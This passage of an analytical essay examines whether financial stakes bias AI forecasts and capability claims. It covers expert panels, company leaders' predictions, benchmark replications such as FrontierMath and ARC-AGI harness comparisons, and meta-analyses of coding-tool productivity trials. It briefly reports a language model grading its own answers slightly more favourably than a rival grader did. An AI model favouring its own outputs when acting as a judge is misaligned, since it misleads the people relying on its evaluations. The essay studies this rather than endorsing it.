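In one question, Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18 per cent. The variation they report implies that the experts' central forecasts have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a bias among the 20 employees would probably go unnoticed unless they averaged nearly 10 points more than the others. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power.

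A March 2026 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago surveyed similar groups but included only 27 industry professionals. A sample that small can reliably detect only a difference of 0.54 standard deviations or more between professionals and outsiders, even if the number of outsiders is unlimited.

Company staff were also less willing to take part. People at leading AI companies made up 18 per cent of the original invitation list but only 8 per cent of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14 per cent of the list and 28 per cent of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups, the main results barely changed. But weighting cannot correct the results if the employees who declined held different views from those who accepted.

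Even a much larger panel would test only part of the accusation. The panel's reports give group figures and unnamed quotations, so employees have little reason to exaggerate for investors, and the prizes reward accuracy. The similar answers are therefore mild evidence that working in the industry does not greatly change what people believe, but they are very little evidence about what the same people tell investors.

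### Why company leaders predict more

The people who run AI companies have made much bolder forecasts in public, several of which Murphy and colleagues quote. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Amodei expected systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in five to ten years.

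In April and May 2026, the panel first answered a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

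Some of the 20-year gap between the panel and the leaders must come from definitions, because the leaders rarely say what would count as their forecasts coming true. The Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake in an earlier comparison. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and treated the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed this out in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report.

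The most common explanation for the rest of the gap is that predicting an early date for AGI helps a company raise money and recruit staff. If this is right, leaders' predicted dates should be later in private, for example in internal budgets, and earlier when they are about to raise money.

Selection could produce the same gap without any dishonesty, since investors might not back a founder who thought AGI was 40 years away. If selection is the cause, leaders should have held similar views before they had a financial stake in AI. Old emails, blog posts and talks might show whether they did.

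If early access to models makes company leaders better informed, their forecasts should be more accurate than other people's, especially over short periods and for their own products. Their technical staff see the same models and should mostly agree with them. The industry group on the panel did not stand out, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because few of its members worked at the leading companies.

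The leaders also disagree. Hassabis's range runs to 2035, while Amodei's ends in 2027, although both run laboratories that would profit from excitement about AGI. Financial interest may affect their forecasts, but it does not by itself determine the date they predict.

### Pressure to predict less

Academics and other outsiders can have reasons to understate how fast AI is advancing. A professor who predicts AGI within five years may worry about looking gullible to colleagues, some of whom decide on grants and promotions.

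The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) offers indirect evidence. It asked participants for forecasts about computers with subjective experience and for guesses about how others would answer. Participants tended to be more confident that such systems would exist by 2040 than they expected their peers to be. One suggested explanation is that social or professional pressure discourages people from voicing early dates, which makes those dates seem rarer than they are. Another is that participants thought they had special knowledge. The results don't show which explanation is right. Digital consciousness is also a more awkward subject for many academics than test scores, so the finding may not apply to other forecasts of AI progress.

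Comparing academics' anonymous and public forecasts, as proposed for company staff, would measure this pressure directly. If their public forecasts are later, the pressure is towards dismissal. Without such a comparison, researchers should not assume that people outside the industry answer free from pressure.

### What happened

Forecasters with no obvious stake in AI companies have mostly expected too little progress. From 2021 to 2023, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which several groups predicted scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, were far above most predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters had the largest errors. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters still predicted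 too little progress.

A larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts discussed long-term risks to humanity, had a similar result. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups underestimated AI progress, even though the superforecasters had a proven record in geopolitics. Language models scored much higher than either group expected on the mathematics test MATH, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and superforecasters underestimated progress the most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

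The pattern continued in the expert panel. The table combines the institute's figures with those Todd collected in October 2026 (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far | Signed error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 | −19 and −44 points |
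| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | −19 points |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual rate of revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | −$10 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% | −1.7 points |

The programming result is uncertain. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so each was worth almost seven points. Todd gives a best score of 53 per cent by the end of 2025, which would double the error to −39 points.

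The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, 277 experts, 57 of them from industry, estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved at the time. The median estimate was 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. AI solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI that November.

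The Brier score is 0.64 for the 2030 forecast and 0.16 for the 2040 forecast. Todd, who took part in the panel and is more optimistic about AI than most of its members, gave a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. One event cannot show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. An earlier survey was much further off. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind, which was about 28 years too late.

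Other forecasts did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts with year-end results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent. The result first appeared to be 66.3, but Epoch AI later corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the error. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low. These errors are modest, and none of the forecasts overstated progress. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

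These results may overstate how consistently forecasters underestimate AI progress. A forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proved wrong in 2026, as the one for FrontierMath was, but a forecast that is too high cannot be proved wrong until 2030. For example, the panel's median expert expects self-driving cars to provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expects 8 per cent, and nobody yet knows whether either is too high. For a fair count, researchers should use only questions whose deadlines have passed.

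The outcomes of these questions also share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and many forecasters assumed that it would partly fade. It lasted, so forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low. Ten questions that depend on the same surprise are closer to one observation than to ten. Had progress slowed in 2026, the same forecasters would have looked more accurate than the company leaders.

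People who warn about AI have also underestimated its progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours at 50 per cent success by the end of the year. Within two months, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 66 hours. Still, underestimates would be unexpected if people who worry about AI routinely exaggerated its pace.

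### The leaders' record

Most of the leaders' boldest forecasts cannot be tested yet. Murphy and colleagues quote eight statements from four companies, and only part of one, Musk's prediction for the end of 2025, had reached its deadline by early December 2026. To judge leaders' accuracy, a researcher has to include their smaller predictions with specific dates.

The share of AI forecasts that come true varies widely between lists, depending on how the compilers choose the entries. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the "loudest" public forecasts. By September 2026 it had settled five, of which only one was right. The annual State of AI Report, which comes from an investor in AI companies, publishes about ten predictions a year and grades all of them. Of 69 predictions, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. In *2025 in AI predictions*,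 jessicata graded 11 forecasts about 2025 and found that eight had overestimated progress. However, jessicata warns that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make memorable predictions about the near future.

The table shows predictions by company leaders and one investor, mostly from these sources and included whether or not they came true. It leaves out claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that AI would soon write most of the code for Meta's own coding agents.

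| Who | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; about half of Anthropic's code a month later |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | DeepMind and a team of mathematicians solve a Millennium Prize Problem | About July 2026 | Missed; OpenAI solved the same problem in September |
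| Eric Schmidt, investor and former head of Google | World-class AI mathematicians | About July 2026 | Came true, by September at the latest |
| OpenAI | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 | Too cautious; AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October |

Six predictions are too few to give a meaningful success rate, but their errors vary in size and direction. Musk's prediction was badly wrong. Hassabis's predicted date was about two months too early, and he was wrong about which company would do it. OpenAI's prediction was too modest, although the company has as much reason as anyone to promise great discoveries.

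Amodei's prediction shows that the verdict on a forecast can depend heavily on who judges it. In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this as true of many teams. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff added to its shared code. Counting throwaway scripts as well might bring the share nearer 90 per cent. Redwood Research pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to claim success, and was more troubled by the failure to admit that the forecast had missed than by the forecast itself. It expected the prediction to take 9 to 15 months to come true, two to three times as long as Amodei had said. That roughly fits Todd's rule of thumb that whatever company leaders promise in six months will take between six and 18.

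Critics of the industry also have a mixed record. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would complete more than four of a set of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025. He also called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy". The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Some panellists who gave AI a low chance dismissed Hassabis's announcement as corporate talk, and one cited the institute's president. A reader who trusted the president over Hassabis because of Hassabis's commercial interest would have chosen the worse forecast.

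Bold forecasts also come from people who do not work for AI companies. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small nonprofit, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's authors (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to 75 per cent in July. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

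Whether a forecast counts as hype can depend on the measure used to test it. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, but he did not specify a success rate. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded eight hours at a 50 per cent success rate. At 80 per cent, the best model in May managed just over three hours.

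In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Naam compared estimates based on METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google had published about real internal research work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated length of tasks AI could handle was 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times that found at Google. For *AI 2027*, the ratios were above 100. Forecasts of slow progress look much more accurate by this measure than they do on FrontierMath. The company data are also notable because OpenAI and Google would have gained by publishing more flattering figures.

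A study should therefore decide in advance how to measure progress, and ask forecasters about both test scores and practical use. It should also score a simple baseline forecast that extends the recent trend, since insiders and outsiders deserve little credit for forecasts less accurate than that baseline.

Above all, disinterested people can still be wrong. In the notation used earlier, a well-matched group without a stake gives an estimate of *c₀*, what interested people would have said without the money, rather than *x*, the truth. On mathematics since 2025, the people with the most to gain from rapid progress were often closer to the truth than those with nothing to gain, and that would be true even if all their forecasts had been biased.

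## Testing claims about what AI systems can do

Researchers can check capability claims without waiting years for an outcome. The most direct method is a paired test, in which the seller and someone without a stake measure the same system on the same task, and the researcher subtracts the independent score from the seller's. Two teams can run exactly the same model on the same questions, whereas medical reviewers mostly had to compare trials that were only similar.

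The two runs usually differ in more than who paid for them, so the gap between them means little until the researcher has checked the following.

| What must match | How a mismatch can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | A company may announce a larger or differently tuned model than the one it sells |
| Computing budget | More reasoning time, or more attempts per question, usually raises the score |
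| Tools and harness (the software that controls what a model can use and remember) | A model that can run code or keep notes may solve problems it would otherwise fail |
| Prompts | Wording and worked examples affect how a model approaches a question |
| Question set | Test makers correct errors and add or drop questions |
| Scoring | A strict program may reject a right answer in the wrong format |

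Even careful teams get slightly different scores for the same model. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored other teams' models on 18 evaluations and compared the results with the published figures. The median difference was about two points, but two programming scores differed by about 13 because the original teams' scripts generated or processed answers differently. A two-point gap is therefore no evidence of bias, and even a 13-point gap may result from differences in method.

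The choice of grader can make little difference to a model's score. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded nine models' answers to cybersecurity tests, including its own, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same answers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 points higher when it graded itself than when Claude graded it, the largest difference for any of the models. Tests with open-ended answers leave a grader more room for favouritism.

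Most company reports don't provide a pair of scores that can be fairly compared. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In a separate count, developers reran the competing models under one setup for eight reports, and copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports for 22.

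Where pairs exist for several companies' models, a researcher can adapt the comparison that Michaely and Womack made within each bank:

favouritism = (company's score for its own model − independent score for that model) − (company's score for a rival − independent score for the rival)

Suppose a company reports scores of 70 for its own model and 60 for a rival's, and an independent tester finds 66 and 61. The company's score is 4 points higher than the tester's for its own model and 1 point lower for the rival's, a difference of 4 − (−1) = 5 points in its own model's favor. A generous setup that helped both models equally would not affect this difference. But the company may know better how to get good results from its own model, so the 5 points could reflect skill as well as bias.

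### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In the best-known comparison of a company's result with an independent one, several things differed at once. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, tested the version OpenAI had released and got about 10 per cent.

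Chance cannot explain a gap that large, because the standard error on 300 problems is about 2.5 points for a score of 25 per cent and 1.7 points for a score of 10 per cent. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing or a different subset of the problems.

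The model had changed too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, found the released o3 did significantly worse than the preview it had tested in December. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. OpenAI's headline figure therefore described a system its customers could not buy, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure sponsorship bias.

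There was a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported a score of over 32 per cent when the model could use Python, while Epoch AI measured 11 per cent with its own harness. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's comment on the difference: "We lack full insight into their methods."

Epoch AI also had financial ties to OpenAI, which had commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the institute needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the test in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions until January 2025.

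Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI was funding it. The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made the complaint public, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the institute should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Several readers objected that a company could still use the problems to choose between versions of a model without training on them. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

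Keeping Epoch AI's tie to OpenAI secret was a serious failure of disclosure. Yet Epoch AI published a score less than half the one OpenAI reported, although the tie would lead one to expect leniency.

One way to check whether OpenAI's access to solutions helped its model is to compare the model's scores on problems with and without solutions available to OpenAI, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* does for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main set, the model solved 52 per cent of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. On Tier 4, the hardest set, it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have, solving 55 per cent of those 20 problems and 25 per cent of the other 28.

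Neither difference is statistically significant. An exact test on the Tier 4 results gives a p-value of about 0.07. For the main set, the 95 per cent interval for OpenAI's advantage runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the comparison can't rule out a substantial benefit from access. Ruling one out would require a much larger hidden set.

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the test's problems, and scores rose across the board, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then ranked first, scoring 87 per cent on the main set and 88 per cent on Tier 4, although OpenAI had paid for the test and Anthropic had no access to the private problems. A researcher who compared a company's score on the old version with an independent score on the new one could easily conclude that the company had understated its results, when the difference came from the corrections.

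### Reporting the best of several attempts

A company can also raise its score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let companies withhold results they disliked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta.

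The organisers replied that any developer could submit more models, so a company that did so was not treating the others unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. Both points may be right, but they don't address the statistical problem. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level, by luck alone. This inflation fades once enough visitors have voted on the released model, provided the ranking ignores the votes from private testing.

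Meta faced a related accusation that the results it published for Llama 4 came from an internal version of the model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta denied this in 2025, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

Forlini mainly examines a more recent case, OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement within hours, and archived copies of the page preserve the earlier versions. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 dropped from 87.8 to 78 per cent, then rose to 83, while Astra's stayed at 97.6. A few answers can change these percentages a lot, because the current Tier 4 has only 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On the 41 private ones,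 the three figures for Fable 5.1 correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, and Astra's to 40.

OpenAI said most evaluation scores vary by a few points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that companies also rerun tests under different conditions to maximise their scores. The archived changes are consistent with both explanations. Astra's reported rate of false statements fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent and later returned to 4.2, while two Anthropic models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a medical test. OpenAI's page did state that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", which biases them somewhat upward.

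A researcher could archive every launch page for a year and count how many later revisions to the scores help the company's own model and how many hurt it. If the two were equally likely, at least 10 of 12 revisions would go the same way only about 4 per cent of the time. Revisions made on the same day often have a common cause, so it is safer to count launches than individual scores.

### One model with two very different scores

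Astra's launch also allowed an unusually good paired test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on the games with both its standard harness and an adapter from OpenAI.

| Who ran the test | OpenAI's adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
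| OpenAI | 99.99% | No figure |
| ARC Prize | 99.9% | 62.7% |

OpenAI and the foundation, an independent tester, get almost identical scores when they use the same adapter. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because scores so close to the maximum have little room to differ. When the foundation uses a different harness, its own score changes by 37 points. Someone who saw only OpenAI's score and the foundation's standard score might have attributed the whole gap to OpenAI's financial interest.

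Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, explains that the adapter lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The run with the adapter scored higher, and according to Willison it cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard run. OpenAI's interest is easier to see in its choice of headline figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with 99.9 per cent, and readers have to look further for the conditions.

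The same results show how a test can understate a system's ability. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. The score rose to 38.3 per cent with two settings that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT and its coding agent, one that kept earlier reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48. A critic who wanted to dismiss the model could have accurately quoted the 13.3 per cent score, even though ordinary customers were using a more capable setup.

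OpenAI and anyone who makes harnesses have an obvious interest in this argument. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. Still, the foundation's own run of Astra confirms the main point.

The case for the standard harness is that it gives every model the same minimal interface. If each company used its own software, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from the model or from engineers who had studied the games. The foundation published both of Astra's scores on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, so it did not hide the higher one.

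The standard harness score is better for comparing models, and the adapter score is better for finding out what Astra can do at all. A fair success shows that a system can do something, but a failure shows only that it did not do it under those conditions. Anyone who claims that a model *cannot* do something therefore needs stronger evidence, and should let its maker propose a setup before calling the failure final. The independent tester can run that setup alongside the standard one, with the same limit on cost.

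### Two trials of AI coding tools

Companies also claim that their tools make people more productive, and testing that claim requires an experiment on people. Two trials of programmers seem to contradict each other, and the one that found the larger benefit came from GitHub, which sells the tool. Farrag (2026) compares their results in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* and warns of possible sponsorship bias in GitHub's studies of its own product.

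| | GitHub's trial (2023) | METR's trial (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub, and MIT | METR, a nonprofit |
| People | 95 freelance programmers | 16 experienced open-source developers |
| Work | Writing a small web server in JavaScript from scratch | 246 real tasks in large projects the developers knew well |
| Tool | GitHub Copilot, which suggested code | Mostly Cursor, a code editor, with Claude models |
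| Time with AI | About 56% less | 19% more |

The studies have different funders, but they also differ in nearly every other way. A language model's training data includes thousands of examples of standard web servers. METR's developers worked on code that they had often maintained for years, so they had less to gain from suggestions and more reason to reject poor ones. Many had also not used Cursor before, which could have made the tool look worse than it was.

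A Google trial helps to separate the effect of the kind of work from the effect of who funded the study. Google, like GitHub, sells AI, but it measured a speedup of 21 per cent among its own engineers on a more realistic task, less than half of what GitHub found. The kind of work therefore probably accounts for much of the contrast with METR's result.

The developers in METR's experiment expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20 per cent, although it had slowed them down. Companies often support productivity claims with surveys of satisfied users, and this result is a good reason to prefer measurements of the time taken.

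METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the design no longer worked. Many developers didn't want to do tasks without AI, so they declined to take part or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The raw results suggested time savings of about 18 per cent for returning developers and 4 per cent for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. The 2025 slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools and is weak evidence about agents that can now finish a day's programming by themselves.

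### What sixteen effects can show

Pooling many trials should help separate the funder's influence from the quirks of any one experiment. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) collected 16 estimates of how AI affects programmers' productivity, from 14 studies. It converted each estimate to Hedges' *g*, the difference in productivity, measured in standard deviations, between programmers with and without AI.

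The average was 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.58. A model that allows for two estimates coming from the same study gave 0.38 (0.09 to 0.67). The studies' quality and the place where the programmers worked both seemed to matter.

| Group | Effects | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of bias | 6 | 0.08 (−0.29 to 0.45) |
| Higher risk of bias | 10 | 0.50 (0.19 to 0.80) |
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 |
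| Company | 4 | 0.19 |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 0.01 |

The difference between the two risk-of-bias groups is 0.42, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.90, so chance could explain it. This is too uncertain to conclude that good studies find almost nothing. "Risk of bias" here refers to methods such as random assignment, not funding.

Maier and colleagues did not test whether the funder mattered, but readers can use their list of studies to code each effect for financial ties. Under a narrow definition, an effect is tied if employees of the company selling an AI coding tool helped write the study of that tool. Four effects meet this definition: one from GitHub's trial, one from Google's trial, and two from field experiments on Copilot that Microsoft researchers co-wrote.

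| | Effects | Laboratory | Company | Open source | Higher risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's employees among the authors | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Others | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The classification of two of the "others" is debatable. One tested a coding tool inside Ant Group, the company that makes it. The other had a Google employee among its authors but tested a research prototype built on an OpenAI model.

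Before comparing the two groups' averages, a researcher should work out what the settings alone would predict. If the funder made no difference, and each effect equalled the average for its setting, the tied group would average

(1 × 0.73 + 3 × 0.19) / 4 ≈ 0.33

and the others

(6 × 0.73 + 1 × 0.19 + 5 × 0.01) / 12 ≈ 0.39

Sellers can run trials inside companies, while universities more often use laboratories. This difference alone would make sellers' studies report slightly smaller effects than independent ones, so a raw comparison could hide a real bias. The two effects that raise the overall average most also come from university researchers, but if sponsorship alone explained large effects, we would expect them to come from sellers.

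The groups are far too small to settle the matter anyway. Maier and colleagues estimate that true effects vary between studies with a variance of 0.22, or a standard deviation of 0.47. Even if every study had been so large that it contained no sampling error, the standard error of the difference between four effects and twelve would be

0.47 × √(1/4 + 1/12) ≈ 0.27

The 95 per cent interval would extend at least 0.53 on either side of the measured gap. A sponsor's influence would have to be about 2.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.76, more than twice the average effect of the tools, to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. Detecting a gap of 0.2 would take about 86 effects in each group.

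*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 45 studies of work ranging from programming to customer support. Its preferred estimate is that AI raises productivity on a task by about 17 per cent. Coupé and Wu tested whether the result depended on the study design, the industry, the tool, or whether researchers measured quantity or quality. They did not test for researchers' affiliations, so the meta-analysis doesn't show whether companies that sell AI find larger effects.

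Coupé and Wu's list includes a useful counterexample from Microsoft researchers, who tested AI coding tools in the workplace and wrote one of only two abstracts, out of 45, that reported no significant effect. The 20 abstracts that gave a percentage claimed an average gain of 33 per cent, while the median of all the estimates Coupé and Wu extracted was 14.7 per cent. These figures cover different sets of studies, but the difference suggests that authors put their larger numbers first. Comparing abstracts with full results, separately for authors with and without financial ties, would be an easy way to check for the gap between results and conclusions that medical reviewers found.

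### Sponsorship bias and publication bias

Publication bias is the tendency for striking or statistically significant results to be published more often than dull ones. It can inflate a whole field's results even without company influence, because researchers and journals also like positive findings. It overlaps with sponsorship bias when a sponsor withholds the results of a disappointing trial.

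Research on AI in education shows how large ordinary publication bias can be. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) combined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After correction, the average benefit was 0.196 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.323), about a third of the uncorrected figure. The effect in a new study could plausibly fall between −1.5 and 1.9 standard deviations, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect in any particular classroom.

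*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), another team's continually updated meta-analysis of mathematics teaching, reports a different result. Its Bayes factor for publication bias is 0.36, so its data are about 2.8 times as likely without such bias as with it. That is weak evidence against publication bias, and the estimated benefit of 0.50 has an interval from 0.00 to 0.72.

A study that confuses selective publication with favorable task choice can get the direction of the sponsor's influence wrong. Suppose a tool's true effect is 0.2. Academics publish only their more exciting results, which average 0.5. The seller publishes everything but chooses tasks that favor the tool, and its results average 0.3. Comparing the two averages would make the seller look more cautious, even though its choice of tasks inflated its results by half.

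One way to separate the biases uses the fact that small, imprecise studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance. If only significant results appear, the imprecise studies in print will show larger effects than the precise ones. A researcher can fit

effect = *a* + *b* × SE + *d* × *V* + *e* × (SE × *V*)

where SE is a study's standard error and *V* is 1 if the study has a tie to the seller and 0 if it does not. Here *a* is the effect that a perfectly precise independent study should find, and *b* is how much imprecision inflates the published results. The difference between sellers' and independent studies that would remain with perfect precision is *d*. If sellers publish their small studies more selectively than others do, *e* will be positive.

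Coupé and Wu fitted the first half of this equation and estimated *a* at 7.4 per cent and *b* at about 1.5. They would therefore expect a study with a standard error of 10 percentage points to report a gain of roughly 22.5 per cent. When they used the square of the standard error instead, the corrected gain was 16.7 per cent, so even the ordinary correction is uncertain by a factor of two. Estimating *d* and *e* would require many more studies with a known tie.

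The method can also mislead, because small studies may show larger effects for legitimate reasons. Maier and colleagues found a strong link between imprecision and large effects, but a second test, for gaps that unpublished studies would leave, showed none. Laboratory trials are often small and use simple tasks that suit AI, which could produce the same pattern.

Studies with a known financial tie may soon be more common in education. Ben Williamson, an education researcher, reports in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* that Google is running randomised trials of its AI tutors in schools in Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and that OpenAI has developed its own way to measure what students learn from ChatGPT. If an independent team repeated one of Google's trials with the same tutor, similar schools and the same examination, there would be a company trial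 and an independent trial to compare. Research on coding tools still lacks such a pair.

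## Testing statements about AI risk

Researchers can check a forecast by waiting for its date and a benchmark result by rerunning the test, but they can't check most statements about large risks in either way. Even ten years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that low estimates of the danger are more accurate than high ones.

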